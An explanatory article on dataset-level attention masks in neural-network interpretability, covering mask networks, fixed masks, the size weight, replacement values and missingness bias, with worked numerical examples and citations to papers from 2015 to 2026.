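# Dataset-level attention masks: showing which input features determine a neural network's output

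## What a dataset-level attention mask is

A dataset-level attention mask is a map, built from many examples, of the parts of the input that a trained neural network needs to produce its output. Researchers make these maps because high accuracy doesn't show which features a network uses. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine an image classifier whose training pictures contain snow only when they contain polar bears. It could get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. If the classifier gave the same answer with the bear hidden and the snow still visible, that would reveal the shortcut.

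### Networks, inputs and masks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which are set during training. The trained network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness of every pixel in an image into ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. We call the network under study the examined network, or F. Its weights stay fixed throughout because the goal is to understand the network as it is.

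A network's input is made up of components. For an image, a component is a pixel. For a simple document classifier, it may be a word count, such as the number of times "drive" occurs in the text. For a language model, it is usually a token, which is a word or part of a word, and a mask keeps or hides the whole token.

A mask, m, gives every component a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means kept and 0 means hidden. F still needs a full list of numbers, so hiding a pixel means substituting a value from the replacement, r, which can be zeros, a blurred copy of the picture, or pixels from another training example. Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the original value, x, with r, so F receives m·x + (1 − m)·r. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.9, replacement 0.1 and mask value 0.25 becomes 0.3.

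For example, a black image of 28 by 28 pixels might have a handwritten 7 inside a 12 by 12 patch near the top left corner. Its mask is an image of the same size, with ones (white) over that patch and zeros (black) everywhere else. The mask keeps 144 of the 784 pixels, about 18%. If F gives 7 nearly the same probability on the masked image as on the original, it didn't need the other 640 pixels, at least with that replacement in their place. A mask of all ones would also pass this test but would be useless because it hides nothing, so a search for masks that preserve the output must also reward hiding as many pixels as possible.

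### What "attention" means here

The word comes from Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*. Some networks have a built-in part that filters the input, which they call explicit attention. If the filter screens out a component, one can swap in reasonable noise and the output will hardly move. They turned this around. Take any network, with or without a filter, find out which components one can swap without much change in the output, and call what remains the network's latent attention. (In their notation the numbers run the other way, with 1 for a component that noise has fully replaced.)

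"Attention" here refers to how the network's output depends on its input, which an investigator infers from outside the network. The method of Grimm and colleagues doesn't require knowing F's architecture, but it does require gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each component of the input.

Most people today associate the word "attention" with the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, where it has a different meaning. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines attention as a weighted sum. For each position in a text, the network computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of every position. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and passes the sum on through the network. These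 weights are part of the computation, so changing them can change the output, whereas F runs exactly the same without a dataset-level attention mask.

It's tempting to read the weights as a free, ready-made mask. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) recounts some grounds for doing so, such as findings that parts of a transformer attend along grammatical relations, and also the studies that dispute the weights' value as explanations. Stronger evidence against the shortcut reading comes from Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*. They point out that a token's share in the result of an attention layer is a product of three factors:

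contribution = attention weight × (length of the token's value vector ÷ length of the output vector) × cosine of the angle between the two

A large attention weight adds almost nothing to the output if the value vector it multiplies is short or at right angles to that output. In two randomly chosen parts of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received a large share of the attention but contributed very little. Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by four measures in several language models, zeroed the value vectors of the highest or lowest ranked, and recorded how much the models' predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst of the four at identifying which tokens mattered to the predictions, even though the test excluded tokens like that first one, which would have counted unfairly against the attention-based measures.

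A mask over the input concerns the whole of F, so even a perfect account of one layer would not be a mask. In later layers, the value vectors come from the output of earlier layers, which has already mixed several tokens together, so an attention weight on the fifth position isn't a weight on the fifth word.

### Dataset-centric and network-centric methods

Grimm and colleagues call their method "dataset-centric", meaning that it needs a trained network and data to run through it. The term is easy to misread as "about the whole dataset". It comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015). Their paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, divides methods for working out what individual neurons do into dataset-centric ones and network-centric ones, which need only the network.

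Dataset-centric methods include showing the images that most excite a given neuron and marking which parts of one particular image made it fire. The standard network-centric method starts from an initial input and changes it step by step, following the gradient, until it has synthesised an image to which the neuron responds strongly. The two kinds of method can give different results. Yosinski and colleagues describe a group of neurons that responds most strongly to dog faces, and all of its top nine training images reflect this. The group also responds to flowers, which the synthesised images partly show, but none of the nine training images contains a flower.

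A later survey, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), describes the dataset-centric approach more narrowly, as feeding a network inputs from a dataset to find the units that respond most strongly. But under the original wording, every mask is dataset-centric, even one for a single photograph, because a mask hides part of an input.

The distinction between local and global explanations is more useful here. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call an explanation local if it explains one prediction and global if it explains a model's behaviour across the entire dataset. They show that 26 existing methods all simulate removing features, and differ only in how they remove them, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effect.

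### Three things called dataset-level

The simplest kind of mask is a per-example mask, which is optimized for a single input. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used 300 steps of gradient descent per image to look for the smallest area to blur that would sharply lower the score for the picture's class. One of their masks, for a picture labeled "chocolate sauce" in the dataset, marked the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When they hid each by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more. They guessed that the training pictures with this label contain more spoons than jars, and looking through some of them seemed to confirm it. They had to look because a mask for one picture can't show whether the spoon matters in others.

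"Dataset-level" can mean three different remedies for this. One is a *mask network*, a second network that takes an input and outputs a mask for it. It is trained on many examples, but each input still gets its own mask. Dabkowski and Gal built one, as did Grimm and colleagues. More recently, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a mask network on unlabelled data alongside a frozen F, then generate each explanation in a single pass.

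Amortisation means training one network to produce explanations for all inputs, instead of solving for each input separately. It saves time only when many explanations are needed, so for a dozen images it is faster to optimise a mask for each one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports about 4.5 hours of training on four graphics processors for a network that explains one image classifier. After about 1,200 images, that network had taken less total time, including training, than a method that optimises separately for each image. Against two other, faster methods, it needed roughly 14,000 and 19,000 images to reach that point.

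The masks also differ. Grimm and colleagues found that the masks from their mask network followed F's output closely and varied little with the details of the individual input, while per-example masks picked up more of each image's particulars. Dabkowski and Gal described much the same contrast but counted it against per-example masks, which they said overfit to the one image and miss the classifier's general behaviour. These views are compatible because a mask that ignores an image's particulars is better for seeing a pattern across the dataset but worse for explaining an unusual case.

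A mask network is therefore trained on a whole dataset, but each mask it produces applies only to a single input. Covert and colleagues classify Dabkowski and Gal's method as one that explains individual predictions. Drawing a conclusion about the dataset requires further analysis of the masks.

People also use "dataset-level" for a *summary of many masks*, which can be per-example masks or the outputs of a mask network. Fong and Vedaldi made an early summary of this kind. They had the impression that animals' faces mattered more to the classifier than their feet, so they took 3,558 images from 76 classes of animal, with the positions of eyes and feet marked, and averaged the mask values in a small window around each mark. The masks were made to stop the classifier recognising the animal, so heavier hiding means greater importance. They hid the eyes more heavily than the feet in all 76 classes,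 a pattern no single mask could have shown. The size of the gap varied a lot. Lower mask values mean heavier hiding, and the values at the feet averaged 3.82 times those at the eyes over 25 tiger pictures, but only 1.07 times over 22 bison pictures.

The remaining sense is a *fixed mask*, a single m used for every input and chosen to preserve F's output on average over the whole dataset. Like a per-example mask, it is just a list of numbers. A fixed mask suits data where each component means the same thing in every input, like a column in a table of patient records. It suits the handwritten 7 less well, because if digits can appear anywhere in the image, the mask has to keep every place where one might appear and may end up keeping nearly everything.

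A fixed mask is not simply the average of the per-example masks, because the same average can correspond to different fixed masks. Suppose an input has two components, A and B. If F's output depends only on A for half the examples and only on B for the other half, the per-example masks average 0.5 for each component, but a fixed mask must keep both in full to preserve every output. Now suppose instead that A and B always carry the same information and F can use either. The per-example masks might keep A half the time and B the other half, which gives the same averages, but a fixed mask can drop one of them entirely.

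### Sufficient regions and destroying regions

So far "what F needs" has been left loose, and it covers two different regions. Dabkowski and Gal define the *smallest sufficient region* as the smallest part of an image that by itself allows a confident classification. The *smallest destroying region* is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. Fong and Vedaldi have the same pair under the names "preservation game" and "deletion game", and they write each as something to minimise. With f(m) for the score F gives the class in question on the masked image, and λ for the price of each pixel:

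- Sufficient region: minimise λ × (total kept) − f(m)
- Destroying region: minimise λ × (total hidden) + f(m)

The sufficient region and the destroying region can look very different. In Dabkowski and Gal's example photograph of seals, the sufficient region is a small piece showing one seal, including part of a face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but F gives "seal" a probability of over 90%. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for a seal.

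The destroying region is larger than the sufficient region because the picture contains redundant evidence. If any one of three seals is enough for F, the sufficient region holds one seal and the destroying region holds all three. The other two seals may well have contributed to the original score, so a small sufficient region doesn't prove that F doesn't use the rest of the picture. The sufficient region can also be the larger of the two. If F recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are visible, the sufficient region must include both wheels, while the destroying region needs to cover only one.

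The mask also doesn't rank the features within either region. A mask value of 0.7 doesn't mean that a pixel is 70% important, or more important than a neighbour at 0.6. Møller and colleagues distinguish methods that look for a minimal set of components from methods that rank all components by importance, and note that earlier mask networks of the same type as theirs could show only whether a component mattered, not how much it mattered compared with others.

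### The papers of 2017

Several groups published learned masks of this kind in 2017. In April, Fong and Vedaldi described masks for individual images, mostly using the deletion game. Dabkowski and Gal followed in May with a mask network for images, trained to find a region that is sufficient for the prediction when kept and destroys the prediction when removed. They cite Fong and Vedaldi's work as parallel to their own. Grimm and colleagues trained a mask network on a version of the sufficiency question, in which F's whole output must stay close to its original value, and applied it to word counts as well as pixels.

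Grimm and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first dataset-centric method for visualising attention in an arbitrary network. They cite neither of the other two papers. Both of those also treat the classifier as a black box, so the claim is hard to defend for images. It is more plausible for text, since neither of the other methods was tried on text.

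## How a mask is computed from many examples

An untrained mask network produces arbitrary masks, so it must be trained to produce masks that hide much of the input while barely changing F's output. Grimm and colleagues, whose paper also circulated as *Latent Attention Networks*, use a loss (the number that training minimizes) with only two terms, the change in F's output and the size of the mask.

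### The objective, step by step

One round of training goes like this:

1. Take an input x from the dataset and run F on it. The result is the original output, F(x).
2. Run the mask network on x. The result is the mask m.
3. Choose a replacement η (the Greek letter eta). This is the r of the earlier formula, except that it may now be a fresh random draw each time, such as another training image.
4. Blend the two, component by component, into the mixed input x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·η.
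5. Run F on the mixed input to get F(x̃).
6. Compute the loss, D(F(x̃), F(x)) + β × mean(m). D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the size weight β sets the price of keeping components visible.
7. Change the mask network's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss. Leave F's weights alone and start again with another input.

Grimm and colleagues repeated this 100,000 times for a classifier of handwritten digits. Their mask is reversed, A = 1 − m, and their loss subtracts β × mean(A). That equals adding β × mean(m) and subtracting the constant β, so both versions have the same best mask.

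D is usually the loss function used to train F. For a digit classifier, this is the cross-entropy between the ten probabilities before and after masking, which is smallest when the two sets agree. D compares the masked output with F's original output rather than the correct answer, so the data need no labels. When F mistakes a 7 for a 1, the mask therefore shows what F needs to repeat that mistake.

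Optimizing a mask to preserve the network's output is different from optimizing it for a high score. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) look for the region that gives the highest score for a class. In one picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. A loss that compares outputs would penalize that increase as it would a decrease.

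Training needs F's gradients because step 7 depends on how the loss responds to each mask value, and that response runs through F. For component i out of n, the rate of change is

gᵢ × (xᵢ − ηᵢ) + β/n

where gᵢ is the rate at which D changes with component i of the mixed input. If a component already equals its replacement, the first part is zero and only β/n remains, which always pushes towards hiding. So an ideal mask hides a black pixel whose replacement is also black, and it hides a word that doesn't occur in the document if the replacement is a count of zero.

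This kind of training needs gradients, so it can't be used with a model that returns only answers. RISE is one alternative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, describes it as averaging F's scores over many random masks.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose F has two input components and computes F(x) = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂. The input is x = (1, 1), so the original output is 2.1. With zeros as the replacement, the mixed input is simply m. With squared error as D, the loss is

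(2.1 − 2m₁ − 0.1m₂)² + β × (m₁ + m₂)/2

Suppose β = 0.4 and the mask starts at (0.5, 0.5). F's output on the mixed input is 1.05, which is 1.05 too low. Raising m₁ reduces the squared error at a rate of 4 × 1.05 = 4.2 and increases the size term at a rate of 0.2, so the net rate is 4. For m₂ the two rates are 0.21 and 0.2, so the net rate is only 0.01. Increasing each mask value by 0.1 times its net rate gives (0.9, 0.501).

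The output is now only about 0.25 too low. Raising m₂ further would reduce the error at a rate of 0.05 but would still increase the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so m₂ starts to fall. The process settles at (1, 0).

Other values of β lead to other masks:

| β | Best mask | Output on mixed input | Squared error | Size term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | (1, 0.5) | 2.05 | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.0175 |
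| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0) | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.85 |
| 16.8 | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.41 | 0 | 4.41 |

At β = 4, raising m₁ increases the size term by 2 per unit and reduces the error by 4 times the current shortfall in the output. The two rates are equal when the shortfall is 0.5, which gives an output of 1.6 and m₁ = 0.8. At β = 16.8, the size term increases by 8.4 per unit. The error falls by at most that much per unit, when everything is hidden and the shortfall is the full 2.1, so the best mask keeps nothing.

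All four rows use the same function F, whose output responds to x₁ twenty times as strongly as to x₂. Only β differs between the rows, so a mask value can't be interpreted without knowing the β that produced it.

Even with β fixed, the mask values depend on the scale of the input and output. If the input were (2, 1), the best mask at β = 4 would have m₁ at about 0.96. If a change of units made every output of F ten times larger, the best mask for the original input at β = 4 would be (1, 0). Output scale matters when comparing papers, because a β of 4 can have a strong effect on the mask for one network and a weak effect for another.

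### Choosing the size weight

Grimm and colleagues used β = 5 for the digits and β = 50 for a classifier of news articles. The size term is a mean, so each component is weighted by β/n, and a vocabulary can have far more entries than a small image has pixels. The larger β therefore does not imply that they hid more of the articles. They chose β based on the results it gave. If it is too low, nearly every component counts as important, and if it is too high, the mixed input is so corrupted that no mask can recover F's output.

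In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) show both ends of this range. They put the mask inside F, where it replaces part of one layer's signal with noise, and measure its size as the number of bits of information it lets through. Because this number grows with k, the number of values in the layer, they express β as a multiple of 1/k. The maps for β = 0.1/k and β = 1/k looked similar. At β = 1000/k and above, the map was uniform and the probability of the correct class dropped to zero.

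Within some ranges, the exact value of β matters little. In the two-feature example, the best mask is (1, 0) for every β from 0.04 to 0.8. But one mask is not enough to determine whether its β lies in such a range, so it is sensible to compute masks at several values.

Fong and colleagues object to weighting the terms in the loss. They write that the terms are "not commensurate", so different weights produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. Instead, they fix the mask's area. For each of several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, they find the mask that gives the highest score. They then report the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level.

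One can also limit how much the output may change. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull et al., 2020) does this for language models with DiffMask, a method that keeps as few tokens as possible while holding the difference between the outputs for the original and masked inputs to a set limit. During training, a weight on that difference rises when the difference is above the limit and falls when it is below. The whole dataset shares one weight, so the limit applies to the inputs taken together, and a particular input can still exceed it.

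In the two-feature example, setting β to 4, the area to 40%, or the permitted output change to 0.5 gives the same mask, (0.8, 0). The area and the output change are easier to interpret than β because a reader can judge, for example, whether 0.5 is a small change in an output of 2.1.

### A separate search for each input, or one network for all

Without a mask network, the same loss can produce a per-example mask by adjusting the mask values directly and repeating the steps above on one input. A mask network is instead trained to lower the average loss over the dataset by adjusting weights that all the inputs share. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) calls this "objective-based" training, which doesn't need finished masks to copy because the loss measures how good each mask is.

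The amount of computation needed to find a mask for a single input varies widely. Grimm and colleagues made 10,000 updates for each per-example mask and 100,000 in all to train their mask network for news articles. Training the network therefore took as many updates as finding ten separate masks, though an update of a network and an update of one mask may not take the same time. Fong and colleagues used 1,600 updates per mask. Schulz and colleagues needed only 10, each on ten noisy copies of the image. With searches that short, the reason for training a mask network has to be something other than speed.

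The usual problem with a per-example mask is overfitting. A mask for a 28 by 28 image has 784 adjustable values and has to work on only one picture, so the search can find patterns that exploit quirks of F. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that stopped F from recognising a cup by adding structured swirls along its rim. To prevent such patterns, they shifted the picture slightly at random during the search, penalised uneven masks, and optimised a coarse mask that they then enlarged, instead of optimising every pixel.

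Schulz and colleagues had a related problem. Their per-example masks showed a grid because some layers of F skip positions in the image, so they blurred the masks. They call this overfitting too, but I hesitate to use that word, because a grid caused by skipped positions does reflect how F works, even if it makes a poor picture.

A mask network can in theory also learn swirls. Dabkowski and Gal point out that this is difficult in practice, because the network would have to produce the right swirls for each new image, and its structure makes some patterns much easier to produce than others. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) makes a similar argument about variational autoencoders, where one network also replaces a separate optimisation for each example. It argues that limiting the network's capacity, or the range of functions it can represent, can prevent overfitting to the training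 set.

Per-example masks have another fault, which De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. Being able to drop part of the input after seeing the answer doesn't mean that the network ignored it. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network F to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. When it does, a search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, since one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. But F was more than 99% accurate, which it couldn't have been by looking at only one digit.

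The mask network takes F's internal state at a chosen depth as input and selects which digits to keep. Given the state after the layer where F combines the digits with the question, the mask network kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. On a question-answering task, searching for a mask separately for each input again produced masks that kept little more than the answer.

Whether a mask network avoids hindsight bias depends on its inputs as well as on the number of examples it trains on. De Cao and colleagues argue that Schulz and colleagues' trained network is still prone to this bias because it takes input from later layers of F, where more of the answer is already available. Grimm and colleagues' mask network receives only x, but if it were large enough, it could compute F's answer from x and have the same problem.

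*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) compares a trained explainer with separate optimisation on a network that flags unusual connections in a changing graph. The trained explainer was 268 times faster per explanation and more stable when the input changed imperceptibly, scoring 0.913 against 0.538. Separate optimisation had an advantage in fidelity, though not on every measure. On fidelity over time it scored 0.836, below the random floor of 0.973. The paper still recommends separate optimisation for a small number of cases where time doesn't matter.

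### What limited capacity costs

If the search for each example's mask succeeds, per-example masks have the lowest possible average loss on the training data, and a mask network can at best match it. The difference in loss is called the amortisation gap, a term from work on variational autoencoders. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that the gap can be a leading source of error in those models and that giving the encoder network more capacity reduces it.

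The mask network in Grimm and colleagues' digit experiment has limited capacity because it compresses each image into 100 numbers and computes all 784 mask values from them. It can produce only the patterns that combinations of those numbers allow, whereas a per-example mask can set each value independently. The mask network will probably lose detail specific to a single image first.

Adding neurons doesn't help if the network lacks the right information. *GRAIL* (2026) trains a network to explain time-series classifiers. The network's design treats every moment in the series alike, so it can't represent importance that depends on position unless the position is given as an extra input. Without that input, the network only learned to output the average of its training targets.

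*Learn to Rank* can combine the two approaches by starting from the trained network's map and making a few gradient updates for the particular image. This recovers some of the detail without a full search, but it takes longer than using the network's map alone.

### Fixed masks and class templates

A mask network learns to use its input only as far as doing so lowers the loss. Dabkowski and Gal gave their mask network a class label along with each picture, so that it could mask whichever object the label named. But the label always matched the picture during training, so the network learned to ignore the label and always masked the dominant object. They fixed this by supplying a false label 30% of the time and, in those cases, rewarding only an empty mask.

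A mask network that ignores x outputs the same mask for every input, so training it amounts to learning one fixed mask. For the earlier two-feature F, with β = 4 and a dataset of two inputs, (1, 1) and (0, 1), the best per-example masks are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0), with an average loss of 0.93. The best fixed mask is (0.55, 0), with an average loss of 1.605. It hides too much of x₁ for the first input, and for the second it incurs a penalty for keeping x₁, which is already zero.

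*Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg, 2017) learns a fixed mask for a network trained on tabular data by giving each column its own probability of being dropped. The loss penalizes every column kept and compares F's output with the correct answer, so the mask finds the columns that F needs to give the correct answer. In the paper's test on simulated data with 40 columns, where the target depended on products of pairs among the first 20, the learned ranking had a correlation of 0.909 with the true one. Replacing one column at a time with its mean, which requires no mask training, scored 0.910, so the learned mask had no advantage on this test.

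Suppose the mask depends only on the class that F predicts for x. The mask network then learns one template per class, which is the best single mask for all the inputs that F assigns to that class. For a digit classifier, it would learn ten templates. The average loss can't be higher than for a fixed mask, because the ten templates could all equal that mask.

How much templates improve on a fixed mask depends on the data. A 12 by 12 digit can occupy 289 positions in a 28 by 28 image, and knowing that the digit is a 7 doesn't help to find it, so templates would be little better than a fixed mask. For news articles, much of what determines which words matter is the class, which a template already takes into account, so the mask network gains less from seeing the individual article.

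This may explain an oddity in the results of Grimm and colleagues. Only 5 of the 15 words that their mask ranked highest for an article about Apple hardware appear in it. Others, such as "disk", "memory" and "boot", are typical of the topic but absent from the article. Grimm and colleagues replaced hidden word counts with zero, so keeping an absent word increases the size term without changing F's output, and an ideal mask would have hidden all such words. They suspect that their mask network had too little capacity for so large a vocabulary, which could plausibly have led it to produce a rough template for the topic. Such a template also reveals the predicted class through which words it keeps, regardless of their counts, which is the fault called encoding.

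## What replaces the hidden parts of the input

A neural network needs a value for every input feature, and no value marks a feature as absent. The earlier two-feature F, for example, computes 2x₁ + 0.1x₂, which requires both x₁ and x₂. Convolutional networks, the most common image classifiers before transformers, slide small filters across a picture and can't skip missing pixels. They therefore process whatever replaces a hidden pixel as they would any other pixel.

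Importance is therefore always relative to the replacement. Grimm and colleagues state explicitly that their masks measure importance against whatever variation the replacement introduces. Suppose F(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. If we instead hide a feature by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it, the output changes by 1.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂, so the order reverses. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear functions, the best ranking on a common test of importance rankings depends on the replacement. It multiplies each weight by the feature's value when hidden features are set to zero, but uses the weights alone when noise is added.

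### When two effects cancel

Now let F(x) = x₁ − x₂ and the input be (2, 2), so the original output is 0. With squared error as D and β = 0.4, the loss is the average squared output on the mixed input plus 0.2 × (m₁ + m₂).

When hidden features are replaced with zeros, hiding both gives F the input (0, 0), and the output is again 0. The error and the size term are both zero, so the best mask is (0, 0). F still depends on both features, since changing either one alone by 1 changes the output by 1. The mask doesn't show this because it hides both features together and their effects cancel.

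Suppose the replacements are instead independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. Equal mask values are now best, since unequal ones stop the two 2s from cancelling. If both values are m, the output on the mixed input is (1 − m) × (η₁ − η₂), and its average square is 2(1 − m)². Raising m reduces this error at a rate of 4(1 − m) and increases the size term at a rate of 0.4. These rates are equal at m = 0.9, so the best mask is (0.9, 0.9).

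Two other replacements give these results:

| Replacement for (x₁, x₂) | Best mask | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The constants 0 and 1 | (0.475, 0) | 0.0975 |
| Independent random values | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.38 |
| One random value, used for both features | (0, 0) | 0 |

The constants 0 and 1 could be the two features' averages over a dataset. Using them as replacements makes x₁ look like the only feature that matters, although F weights the two features equally apart from the sign. The last row covers the case where the two features are equal in every training example and the replacement is a whole training example. F outputs 0 on all such data, so neither feature has to stay visible for the output to remain 0.

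### Constants

A constant works best where the data have a natural default. Grimm and colleagues suggest zero for word counts and for images with only black and white pixels. Photographs have no default color, and Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch over the hidden part may act as evidence of grass and raise F's score for classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". They call this introduced evidence and warn that blurring, noise and cropping produce it too.

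Like green patches, black patches are not neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and gave the results to a convolutional network. Depending on which patches were black, the network classified a flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle, a cliff dwelling or a crossword puzzle, which scattered black squares look a bit like. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the network's new answers were unrelated to what was still visible. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

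They also tested how much the replacement color matters by running LIME with eight different colors. LIME switches patches of one picture on and off and scores each patch by its effect on the output. For the convolutional network, the highest-scoring patches under one color agreed with those under another hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

Missingness bias can also cause a version of the cancellation problem. If F already assigns a class to an image made entirely of the replacement, a mask for that class can hide everything. This is a realistic worry because Picard and colleagues found that classifiers confidently predict some class for most standard replacements, even with none of the original picture left. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain scan classifier that leans towards "healthy" as black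 patches cover the scan, even when the tumour stays visible. For a healthy scan, a mask that uses black patches might then keep almost nothing, and we would learn little from it about how F rules out a tumour.

### Masks that act as adversarial patterns

The mask itself can introduce evidence, because it controls where the replacement is applied and how strongly. With a black replacement, a mask value of 0.98 turns a brightness of 0.9 into 0.882. Thousands of changes this small, each in a direction given by F's gradient, can add up to an adversarial pattern, meaning a change that alters the classification but is too small for people to see. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask of this kind that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat but gives no useful information about which part of the picture shows the cat.

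Masks meant to destroy a prediction seem more prone to artefacts than masks meant to preserve one. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) saw this difference in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. They suspect that lowering the score of one class out of 1,000 is easier than keeping that class recognisable, because raising the score of any of the other 999 is enough.

Dabkowski and Gal use several remedies together. Like Fong and Vedaldi, they enlarge a coarse mask and penalise uneven ones. Their smoothness penalty sums the squared differences between the mask values of neighbouring pixels. A drop from 1 to 0 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, while the same drop spread over ten equal steps adds only 0.1. The penalty therefore discourages fine patterns, but it also discourages sharp outlines.

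Their other remedy is to draw a new replacement each time they apply a mask during training. Half the time it is a heavily blurred copy of the picture, and otherwise it is a random color with noise added. A pattern that works only against black, or only against blur, then fails on many of the draws. They report that this greatly improved the masks. It makes any particular replacement harder for the mask network to exploit, though the replacements still aren't neutral.

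### Blur and random noise

Blur avoids the hard edges of a black patch and makes it difficult for a mask to add fine detail. But it removes only fine detail, and Dabkowski and Gal note that it works poorly on scenes such as seashores and mountains, which consist mostly of large, smooth areas. A mask that uses blur can therefore miss shortcuts, such as recognising polar bears by the snow. A blurred snowfield is still white, so if whiteness is enough for F, a mask can hide the entire picture without changing F's output from "polar bear", and so fail to show that F relies on the snow.

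Random noise removes more information. Grimm and colleagues used random colors, drawn separately for every pixel, to explain a large photograph classifier. As in the cancellation example, random draws make it unlikely that the replacement reproduces F's output by coincidence. But photographs rarely contain anything like this noise. Chang and colleagues compared masks made with the average color, blur and random colors, and found artefacts with all three. They think these artefacts may come from fooling the parts of F that detect edges.

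Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that avoids both problems. They tested 11 replacements, measuring how much each lowered F's class scores and how far the altered images were, inside F, from the nearest training image. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training images. They got a better compromise by using gradient descent to construct an image that brought the signals entering F's last layer close to zero. An image that does this in one network may not do it in another, so each network needs its own.

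### Another training example

For their image mask networks, Grimm and colleagues replaced the hidden parts of the input with values from a randomly chosen training example, a method they call *bootstrapped noise*. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and a randomly chosen photograph is guaranteed to be one of them.

Mixing the input with a realistic replacement often produces an unrealistic image. If a mask keeps the left half of a ship and takes the rest from a picture of a horse, F receives half a ship joined to half a horse. At a mask value of 0.5, it receives both pictures superimposed.

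The other example can also contain features that affect F's output. Suppose the input is a 7 on a black background and the replacement is a picture with a 3 somewhere else. If the mask keeps only the 7, F receives an image with two digits. The mask can prevent this by keeping the black pixels where the 3 would appear. If the replacement is zeros, keeping a black pixel makes no difference, so the same F and image can yield different masks depending on the replacement. A kept background pixel may mean only that another digit there would change F's output.

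The same applies to words. Grimm and colleagues report using bootstrapped replacement for their per-example masks. The top 15 words for an article on PC hardware include "bike" and "sale", which don't appear in it. The dataset also has groups for motorcycles and items for sale, so the mask may be keeping those counts at zero because replacing them with counts from other articles could change F's output. This explanation is a guess based on one article.

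### Filling in from what is visible

A generative model can fill the hidden region with something that fits its surroundings. Chang and colleagues aim to estimate what F would answer, on average, over all the plausible ways to complete the visible part:

F's answer given the visible part = average of F(visible part + fill), over fills that suit the visible part

The generator requires each pixel to be either fully visible or fully hidden, so Chang and colleagues treat each mask value as the probability of keeping that pixel. They draw masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities, fill in the hidden pixels with the generator, run F, and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent. This takes about a minute per image.

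On 1,971 images, masks made with the strongest of their generators had the smallest share outside the box people had drawn around the object. They count anything outside the box as an artefact, which is questionable because the accurate mask for a classifier that relies on snow lies outside the box. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built a similar fill into three existing methods and also found that the explanations became less sensitive to the methods' settings.

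The case against generative fills is strongest when the classifier relies on a shortcut. Picard and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the mask hides the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a husky in winter. If the mask hides the dog, the generator may well put snow there too. Either way, the filled image still contains the snow that F relies on.

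Fills can even make a mask keep a feature that F doesn't use. Suppose F(x) = x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ throughout the training data. If the mask keeps x₁ and hides x₂, a good generator can fill in x₂ from x₁, so the output is unchanged and the mask (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1). Drawing x₂ independently of x₁ would rule out (1, 0) but create pairs that never occur in the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes this as a choice, depending on the purpose of the explanation, between being true to the model and being true to the data. Independent replacement seems the better default for finding out what F relies on, because it can't restore information that the mask has hidden.

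### The out-of-distribution objection

A well-known objection to independent replacement is that masked inputs are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the data F was trained on. The concern is usually that F's output may change because the input is strange rather than because it has lost information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this version too weak. They argue that, for a single trained network, the change in the features is unambiguously the cause of the change in the output. Training on such inputs would have produced a different network.

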